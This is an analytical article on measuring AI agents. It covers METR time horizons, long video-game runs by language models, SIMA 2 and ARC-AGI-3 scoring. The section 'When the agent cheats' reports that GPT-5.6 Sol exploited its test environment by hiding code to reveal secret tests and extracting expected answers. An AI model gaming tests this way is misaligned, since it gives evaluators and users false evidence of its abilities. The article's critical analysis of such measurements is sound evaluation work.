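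Doublings of the time horizon also don't necessarily represent equal amounts of progress, although the logistic fit assumes they do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are near or beyond opposite ends of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the 17-fold rise between them probably exaggerates the improvement.

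### From 16 hours to several days

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of what a horizon implies about longer jobs. METR gave it a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. We can take "several days" to mean a 40-hour working week and, for now, treat the 16 hours as exact.

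The two horizons determine the logistic curve. Because the 80% horizon is one quarter as long as the 50% horizon, β = 1 and the formula reduces to p = 16/(16 + t). For a 40-hour task, this gives 16/56, or 29%. Rounding the 80% horizon to 4 hours has little effect on the result. If it were 3 hours and 6 minutes, β would be about 0.84 and the prediction would be 32%.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work the task would take a human. The agent therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If the half-life is 16 hours, the agent's chance of success halves with every additional 16 hours, so its chance of completing a task of t hours is p = 0.5^(t/16). For a 40-hour task, that is about 18%.

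| Human time for the task | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 29% | 18% |
| 80 hours | 17% | 3% |

The curves nearly agree for jobs of up to two days, where most of the tests are. They separate at about the length where "several days" begins. If the milestone requires 50% success on 40-hour jobs, the agent fails on both curves. If it requires 25%, the agent passes on the logistic curve and fails on the other.

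If the agent gets extra attempts, the two curves can again disagree, this time at a higher success threshold. Suppose it gets three independent attempts at each job and somebody can easily pick out a good one. The chance of at least one success is 64% on the logistic curve and 44% on the half-life curve, so the agent meets a 50% criterion on the first curve but not on the second. Both figures are probably too high, because the agent may fail the same jobs every time, in which case retrying doesn't help.

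There is some reason to prefer the logistic curve. A half-life of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of 5 hours and 9 minutes, but the reported horizon is shorter. Fitting the half-life model to the 80% point instead would lower its predicted success rate on a 40-hour task to 11%, so its predictions depend on which point the analyst uses. The logistic curve passes through both points, but this is only weak evidence for it because it has two adjustable parameters.

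A better argument is that jobs of the same length differ in kind. An agent might nearly always finish a week-long translation of code from one language to another, but nearly always fail at a week-long search for a rare bug. Even if each kind of job has its own constant failure rate, the average success rate falls more slowly than a single half-life predicts, because agents keep finishing the easy kinds at lengths where they almost never finish the hard ones. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes would also do better than a constant rate of fatal errors suggests. But choosing confidently between 29% and 18% would require testing agents on many week-long jobs.

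The words "at least" may matter more than the curve. If the true 50% horizon were 40 hours, the agent would by definition have a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task under either model.

### Too few long tasks

The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. In its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A prediction for a 40-hour task therefore depends almost entirely on extrapolating a curve fitted to shorter tasks.

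An agent has to fail at some tasks before anyone can say where its ability ends. If it completes most of the longest ones, the results fit a horizon of 20 hours nearly as well as one of 60. Claude Opus 4.6's interval, for example, runs from 5 to 66 hours, or from less than a working day to more than a working week. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on such results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In a progress report one month after the January release, METR (2026) already described the enlarged collection of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them.

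The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR measured how long people took for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 have estimated times. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Claude Mythos Preview, that would turn 16 hours into anything from 7 to 37. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

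METR's task lengths also depend on whom it times. The people in its tests know how to program but don't know the particular project, like a new contractor. Naam notes that a specialist in the field could be much faster, by some estimates up to ten times. A task that METR counts as 16 hours might take such a specialist an hour and a half or two hours. An employer who takes "two days of work" to mean two days of her most experienced engineer's time would expect far too much of the agent.

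The shortage of tasks isn't new. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' results depended on tasks of one to four hours, of which METR had only 14. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems and raise its horizon, perhaps without intending to. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of the original paper conceded that METR had made about as few tasks as it could while getting acceptable error bars. Good tasks are expensive, and longer ones cost more. Timing three people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person, and some of them would fail the task.

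Some analysts get round the shortage by converting other scores into horizons. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long, roughly a working week. Todd derived the estimate from Anthropic's internal index of general capability by extending a relationship that held for earlier models with shorter horizons. This did not require running an agent on a single 40-hour task.

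### When the agent cheats

The estimate can also depend on how a tester treats cheating, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed in June 2026. METR (2026) counts an agent as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for Sol than for any public model it had tested in the same harness.

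METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Under that rule, Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. METR also tried discarding the cheating attempts, which removed the data for several of the longest tasks. According to R&D World, that gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

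Under the half-life model, these horizons imply success rates of 9%, 68% and 90% on a 40-hour job. The rule for scoring Sol's cheating affects these rates much more than the choice of curve did for Claude Mythos Preview. METR does not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement.

The usual rule still makes sense for someone who wants work done, since a payments program that passes its tests by copying the expected answers would be useless to a shop. But the rule's estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low for what Sol *can* do, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if the loopholes had been closed. The 270-hour estimate measures Sol's ability to pass METR's tests by any means, which is not the ability in question. Discarding the attempts avoids having to count them as failures or successes, but leaves too little data at the task lengths that matter.

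Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tests would be better than choosing among the three numbers. METR had already rewritten or removed some tasks in January, partly because they were easy to exploit. It also suspects that the wording of the prompts in its harness affects how often a model cheats, so Sol might cheat more or less often with different prompts.

A milestone claim should therefore state its rule on cheating along with the harness and the success rate. It should also disclose who could edit the result. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The published finding was unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the review did not soften it much.

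### Is 50% too low?

Marcus objects to rating a system by how long humans take on tasks it completes only half the time. The objection is fair for many purposes. Few people would accept a 50% success rate in preparing their tax returns, for example. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. On the logistic curve for Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon falls from 16 hours at 50% to 4 hours at 80%, an hour and 47 minutes at 90%, and just under 10 minutes at 99%. Headlines could therefore credit the same agent with two days of work or ten minutes, depending on the success rate used.

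METR has responded by publishing the 80% horizon as well. *Against the METR graph*, a hostile assessment by Nathan Witkin, acknowledges that the 80% figures improve at a similar rate, even though the tasks are much shorter. So the objection is stronger against claims about what an agent can do today than against claims about how fast agents are improving. METR's January note also puts more weight on the long-run trend than on the exact horizon of any one model.

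The 50% threshold also has a statistical justification. Near the middle of the curve, agents succeed and fail often, and both outcomes help to locate the horizon. At 99%, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the estimate depends on a few failures, some of which may be the tester's fault. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent will appear to succeed only 99% of the time. METR's January revision changed or removed tasks because of problems like this, including confusing instructions and scoring errors. An 80% horizon is a more demanding standard, but it comes from the same fitted curve and is subject to the same doubts about human times and missing long tasks.

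Neither percentage suits every milestone. What METR can usefully supply is the curve, so that people with different needs can apply their own bar.

### Tidy tasks

Witkin's larger complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he quotes METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work. A program must be able to score every answer, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and few have severe consequences for mistakes. Lee adds that in a real workplace the task may be unclear, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

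These differences probably matter more over several days than over an hour. A programmer with an hour-long task can often finish it from the instructions alone. Over a week, she will usually have to ask somebody a question, wait for an answer, and deal with another team's change to something she depends on. A 40-hour task without any of this would test sustained programming, which is only part of a week's work.

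Naam argues that the resulting error is large. Using figures Google and OpenAI have released about their own research work, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons converted from general capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. His comparison is a reason for caution about the conversions, but it is weaker evidence against METR's measurements because its long horizons are extrapolations. He also had to adjust OpenAI's figure to account for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible.

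METR acknowledged from the start that its tasks were narrow, and it has tried to find out how much that matters. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other kinds of work, including driving and operating a computer through its screen, though the data for many of these were less reliable. METR's more recent tests rely less on large collections of neat problems. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its September release, concentrating on long, difficult work. One task was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

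In November METR updated its time-horizon chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, which is its own researchers' job, the researchers considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

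## Long video games as a test of agents

Long tasks are expensive for evaluators to write and time, but video game studios have been making them for decades. Qingze Hu, a hobbyist, writes in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that a Pokémon game takes a person about 25 hours. That is longer than almost all of METR's tasks.

Games also have a clear goal, and anyone watching can see when the player has reached it. Getting there takes thousands of decisions, and the player has to plan ahead and remember things, such as where a locked door was. David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red in February 2025. He wanted to learn how the model performs when it works for a very long time, as he explained in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*.

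Researchers tested agents on games long before language models could play them. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a war game, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game. These results were impressive because both games hide information from the players and require them to plan while acting quickly. But each system had trained on a single game, so AlphaStar could not play Dota 2 or do unrelated tasks such as booking a flight. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) notes in *SIMA 2* that early agents trained from scratch to act in virtual or physical surroundings largely failed outside the settings they had trained in. A general language model that plays Pokémon is interesting because nobody built it for the game, so its skill there might carry over to other work.

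### The Pokémon runs

In Pokémon Red and Blue, the player explores towns and caves, wins eight badges by defeating gym leaders, pushes boulders onto switches in a cave called Victory Road, and finally beats four elite trainers and a champion. The human speed record for Red is 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to TweakTown.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model on Hershey's stream, never finished the game. It received screenshots with an overlay to help it interpret the map, facts from the game's memory, and a navigation tool, but still spent dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City. GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* reported that when the model finally found the way out, it jumped down a ledge and trapped itself in the city again. After about 35,000 actions, it had reached only the area of the third gym.

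Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run took 406 hours, about 16 times as long as a person takes. The operator was Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, and his harness did much more than Hershey's. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that the harness supplied data from the game's memory, a text map of the explored area, summaries of earlier play about every 100 actions, and two helper agents, one for planning routes and one for solving boulder puzzles. Zhang also kept changing the harness during the run. On his project page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), he admits to giving one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

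OpenAI's models needed fewer steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3. GPT-5's run took just under a week. Step counts are hard to compare between projects, though, because each harness defines a step differently. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* adds that the projects using other companies' models gave those models significantly more help than Claude got.

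Zhang later raced two Gemini models through Pokémon Crystal, a longer game. Gemini 3 Pro finished with all 16 badges while Gemini 2.5 Pro had four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. A race between two models from one developer is better evidence of model progress than two finishes by different teams.

Claude took until May 2026 to finish Pokémon Red. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes where each version got stuck. Claude Opus 4.5 reached an office building called Silph Co. after 29,000 steps and then spent 50,000 more inside it. The key it needed was on the floor, but the model treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook the key for a person. A later mansion with switches and barriers took another 112,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 was far more efficient and reached Victory Road in about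 30,000 steps, but it was stuck there for months because it didn't recognise the floor switches for the boulders. Some viewers attributed this to poor vision. One who followed the run closely thought it saw the switches but dismissed them as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game. Its harness had also changed to let the model zoom in on the screen, save screenshots for reference and enter more button presses at once. But Hershey had removed some older help, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. Nobody ran Opus 4.6 in the new harness, so we can't credit the finish entirely to the better model, although Opus 4.7 could see the switches without the zoom.

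The most recent runs use much less help. Anthropic said in its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, from raw screenshots with no maps or navigation aids. The company gave no step count and published no harness code. A month later, OpenAI said in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness.

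Hu checked the beginning of Anthropic's claim with his own 800-line harness. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, it summarised its progress and the harness deleted the older history. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This was a single run covering about an eighth of the badges, but it supports the claim that Fable 5 needs little help.

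Since several models can now reach the first badge, newer tests also measure speed. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the frames of game time a model uses to get there in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 used about 160,000, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,000 and Grok 4.6 477,000. The human record is about 40,000. The Game Boy runs at roughly 60 frames a second, so Opus 5 took about 45 minutes of game time and the record holder about 11.

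Taking four times as long as the record can still be an ordinary human pace. Karten and colleagues timed people to the first gym in a different game, Pokémon Emerald. Their best speedrunner took 18 minutes, and the average player took 82. The agents in that test were slower than the average player, with their thinking time counted. All five models used the same harness. The fastest, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 2 hours and 24 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 and 21 hours.

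### What the model did itself

Karten and colleagues suggest describing a run under five headings: how the harness presents the game to the model, what tools it offers, how it handles memory, what feedback it gives, and whether anyone trained the model for the game. A simpler version is to list the jobs a player has to do and ask who did each one.

In September 2026, a program called Jev "beat" Pokémon Red in under a week, much faster than Claude. Jev isn't a language model; it can only pick an option from a list and output a confidence level. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 monitored the game log and rewrote the options whenever Jev got stuck. The list of changes to the harness grew to 474 entries.

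| Job | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Blue | Fable 5 in Hu's FireRed run | Jev in Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what is on the screen | The model, with data from the game's memory | The model | The harness |
| Finding the way | A map from the harness and a route-planning helper | The model | The harness, which lists the options |
| Remembering | Regular summaries | The model's own notes and summaries | The harness, which supplies the relevant facts |
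| Getting out of dead ends | The model, a puzzle helper and the developer | The model | Claude Opus 5, the developer and viewers |
| Choosing the next move | The model | The model | Jev, from the list |

Jev's own contribution was choosing well from a short menu. As a check, another developer let Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left the first town.

Gemini's helpers are harder to judge because both were copies of Gemini. The model planned its own routes and solved its own boulder puzzles, but a person had noticed that the game would require these skills and written a specialist for each. An agent starting an unfamiliar office job would have to work out for itself which skills the job required. Zhang defends the map on the grounds that people form mental maps as they play and current models can't. That is reasonable if the question is whether Gemini can finish the game with suitable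 tools, but the result is then little evidence of how well Gemini navigates unaided. By early 2026, Gemini had also finished Blue without the map or the prepared helpers, although it could still write its own route-finding programs.

The same questions apply to other games. GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a 3D puzzle game, in about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Astra solved the puzzles and planned the movements itself, but the harness supplied the character's position. The harness also paused the game while the model was thinking, so the run didn't test whether Astra could react in time.

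### Walkthroughs in the training data

Even with a thin harness, a model can get a great deal of help from its training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, which is full of Pokémon guides. Hu had told Fable 5 not to rely on information about the games from its training. When he later read its reasoning, he found a plan on turn 78 to collect an item called Oak's Parcel, which the game didn't mention until 141 turns later.

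So Hu tried the same model and harness on a game without well-known guides, a fan-made version released in January 2026 in which the player joins the villains. Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, compares the two runs after 2,000 turns each:

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | 73.50 dollars | 113.44 dollars |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
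| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |

In the fan-made game, Fable 5 walked past a building that heals Pokémon. When a task sent it to that building hours later, it didn't realize it was the one it had passed, and went back to its base. It was still taking notes and wasn't going in circles much more than before, so Hu concludes that its weakness is turning pictures into a map.

The comparison suggests that memorised guides account for some of the threefold difference, but it can't show how much, because each game was run only once and the fan-made game starts in a harder maze. Hu's proposed next experiment would be a better test because it would keep the look of FireRed but secretly rearrange its geography, so that the guides would mislead the model.

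Memorised guides can't explain everything either. Earlier Claude models drew on the same guides and failed to finish, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that the models know the outline of the plot but little about how to solve individual puzzles. OpenAI also cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. The first Slay the Spire is well documented, so some of its strategy would carry over, but no guide could have listed the cards the model would draw. ARC-AGI-3 goes further by using puzzle games that are new to the agent.

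### Agents in unfamiliar worlds

SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, is the most systematic attempt to test general skill in commercial games. It receives the same video as a human player and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal data. The SIMA Team built it by training a small Gemini model on recordings of people playing, then having it practice on tasks that a program or model could check. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the test tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed only 7%.

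*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports that the first SIMA succeeded at 34% of a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, a space exploration game it had trained on, while experienced players succeeded at 60%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's average success rate in the training games and came close to the human level in them.

For a harder test, SIMA Team kept Minecraft and ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village, out of the training. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's in both games. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while the first SIMA had managed only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. On their first attempts, people who had never played these games succeeded at about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. SIMA Team says SIMA 2's initial ability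 in new games is approaching that of such beginners.

The human scores were low partly because the players had the same time limits as the agent and often ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to fail because it explored badly. SIMA Team also had to use first attempts, because people learn so fast that they no longer count as beginners after two or three tasks. A person who starts at 19% may be doing much better a few hours later. SIMA 2 can also improve, by practising on tasks that Gemini sets and scores. It needed repeated rounds of training, but on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA it eventually scored close to human recordings, and sometimes higher, as judged by Gemini.

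SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic streets and landscapes generated by another AI system, Genie 3. The agent could find its way to objects there, but SIMA Team reports only examples, not success rates. The tasks in all these worlds were short, such as gathering wood or finding a campfire. The results are good evidence that the agent's skills transfer between games, but almost no evidence about whether it can work for days. The Pokémon runs are long, but most take place in very familiar games, so they are weaker evidence of transfer.

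### Unlimited time and cheap mistakes

Finishing a game shows that an agent can pursue one goal through tens of thousands of steps while keeping only a small part of its history in view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do this. After narrowly losing to the final champion, Opus 4.7 remembered to buy healing items before trying again, which required connecting the loss to a purchase it had to make elsewhere. Opus 4.6 had months to get through Victory Road and didn't, so having plenty of time doesn't guarantee success.

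Having many steps helps an agent a great deal, because it can make progress by chance. Opus 4.5 picked up the key in Silph Co. for no apparent reason after ignoring it for weeks. Hu expects that Fable 5, given a hundred thousand steps, would probably get through the prologue and the first of the fan-made game's four regions in much the same way. In a real job, that many steps would cost the employer money and keep the customer waiting.

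Mistakes also have only minor consequences in Pokémon. A player who loses a battle wakes up at the last healing centre with less money and can try again. Jev walked into a closed door 53 times and lost to the champion before winning later that day.

Finishing a long video game can't establish that an agent has the success rate required by a milestone such as "three days of work unaided", because the agent can retry after failing in the game, while some mistakes at work can't be undone. Suppose a game contains 50 obstacles and an agent has a 60% chance of getting past each one on any attempt. If it can retry freely, it will finish after about 83 attempts on average. If a single failure ends the job, its chance of finishing is 0.6⁵⁰, which is less than one in a hundred billion. Most work lies between these extremes. A bookkeeper, for example, can correct a wrong entry but may never recover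 a payment to the wrong supplier. Simulated and real shops run by agents are closer to this kind of work, since a shop that loses money can't go back to an earlier point.

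## ARC-AGI-3: games the agent has never seen

A model that finishes Pokémon may have been trained on guides to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests to track how far AI is from human-level general intelligence, set up its own studio to make games that no guide covers. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 135 small puzzle games, which was released in March 2026.

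Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

A game of this kind might have a green square, a grey bar and a purple frame. One key moves the square left, and when the square touches the bar, the bar grows by a cell. After a dozen moves, the player may guess that the bar has to reach the frame, try it, and arrive at a second level with two bars and a wall. The real games have at least six levels, and the later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

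The designers tried to leave out anything a player could know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and green never means "go". Players need only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. The designers also compared the games with one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

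ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different rules. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of them, which it calls semi-private because running them through a developer's service carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other 55 for a competition. Only private games count towards the official leaderboard.

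ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. They received no instructions and had one attempt at each game. Each earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level.

### Counting moves

The score for a level compares the agent's number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h:

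level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Scoring counts an agent's actions in the game but not its thinking. ARC Prize's scoring rules set the baseline at the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level.

Suppose five people complete an invented level in 12, 15, 20, 31 and 54 moves. The baseline is 20, so an agent that needs 25 moves scores (20/25)², or 64%. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best person's move count as the baseline, which is 15 here, and capped a level's score at 100%.

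| Agent's moves | Score with the median baseline | Score under the launch rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 115% | 88% |
| 20 | 100% | 56% |
| 25 | 64% | 36% |
| 50 | 16% | 9% |

ARC Prize changed the rule in April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as one reason: in at least one level, an early choice that the player had to make blindly could rule out the shortest route, so a lucky person could set a baseline that good reasoning alone would not match. (The paper's printed equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a maximum of 1.32, but its text and the scoring rules both give 1.15.)

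Squaring the ratio of baseline moves to the agent's moves means that blind search scores poorly. ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, so the lowest score for completing a level is 4%.

Each game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/21 and the last 6/21. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four of six levels gets at most 10/21, or about 48%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

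Very different agents can therefore score 30%. One might solve three games in ten as efficiently as a typical successful person and make no progress in the rest. Another might complete every game but take 1.8 times the baseline number of moves throughout.

### Why the average person scores about half

ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. These can both be true because a game counts toward the 100% if just two people solve it, while the 48% average includes everyone who got stuck.

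According to ARC Prize's own counts for the 25 public games, people solved the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played a game called r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

The counts also allow a rough check of OpenAI's estimate. For each game, ARC Prize lists how many levels the ten best players completed. Since an incomplete game has a maximum possible score, these numbers put a ceiling on the human average. Across the 25 games, that ceiling is between 59% and 64%, depending on how far the unlisted players got. The average would reach it only if every player matched the baseline on every level they completed. But the baseline is a median, so nearly half the people who complete a level use more moves than that, and squaring lowers their scores considerably. An average of 48% is therefore about what one would expect. Confirming the exact percentage would require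 recalculating every score from the replays.

The estimate probably understates what people could do with more patience. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20. Players earned $5 per solved game and had more games to play, so they had good reason to give up on a hard one. But the estimate appears to cover only the public games, and the average person would presumably score lower on the harder private ones.

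A forum commenter, momom2, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose the measure to get the result. The criticism is partly right. ARC Prize discarded or revised the games that people couldn't solve, so the 100% is a result of how it selected the games. The early AI scores were also on a different scale, on which the average person would have scored about 48%. But the choice of measure can't account for most of the gap at launch, because the models' scores of half a per cent were also far below 48%.

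momom2 also argues that the scoring is nearly binary and measures little except whether an agent matches the best human. This is less convincing, particularly now that the median is the baseline. Models have since scored 8%, 30% and 63%, and an agent that takes twice as many moves as the median person still gets a quarter of the marks.

### From half a per cent to a perfect score

At launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the April rule, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved into first place with 0.50%. Scores then rose within months.

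| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model completed five public games no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had too little time to test it at its highest reasoning effort, so the model may be able to score higher than 30.16%.

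By late November, OpenAI was no longer the only developer with a score near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't specify the harness used for each score. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100% probably also come from harnesses that use the developer's own memory features.

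Other recent models still do badly. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, despite scoring 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's 2019 test, in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of example grids. Evidently, a model that can find a rule in examples chosen for it may still be unable to collect the examples itself.

### What the model keeps between moves

ARC Prize wrote in March that the official leaderboard would use no harness. It actually used a very thin one, because a model can't play without one, and ARC Prize now calls it the Standard harness.

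To choose a move, a reasoning model produces a long stretch of private reasoning and then a short reply. On move 40 of the invented game, it might reason that the bar grows only when the square touches it from the left, that this explains two earlier failures, and that the next three moves should be up, up and right. It then replies "up", perhaps with a brief note. The Standard harness keeps the reply but discards the reasoning, so on move 41 the model sees its past moves and notes and has to reconstruct whatever the notes left out. The version OpenAI examined in July also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

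The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces old material with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI measured the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol using the public games. Retained reasoning and compaction together raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't report how much each setting contributed. The Decoder compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the private games, which are harder.

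ARC Prize gives a fuller comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It ran the same model on the semi-private games in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

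The harness raises the score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. The amount of reasoning per move hardly affects the score with the adapter, but without it the score rises with more reasoning, apart from an odd dip at low effort. A plausible explanation is that a model that has to rebuild its understanding on every move needs a lot of reasoning each time, whereas one that retains it can do most of that reasoning once. The run with the adapter was also cheaper, at $18,817 for a score of 99.9%, compared with $26,098 for 62.7% without it. Even so, it cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 in fees for each game a person attempted.

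### Is the extra memory fair?

OpenAI justifies the adapter by saying that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A test that switches this off is a poor measure of how well those products cope with an unfamiliar problem.

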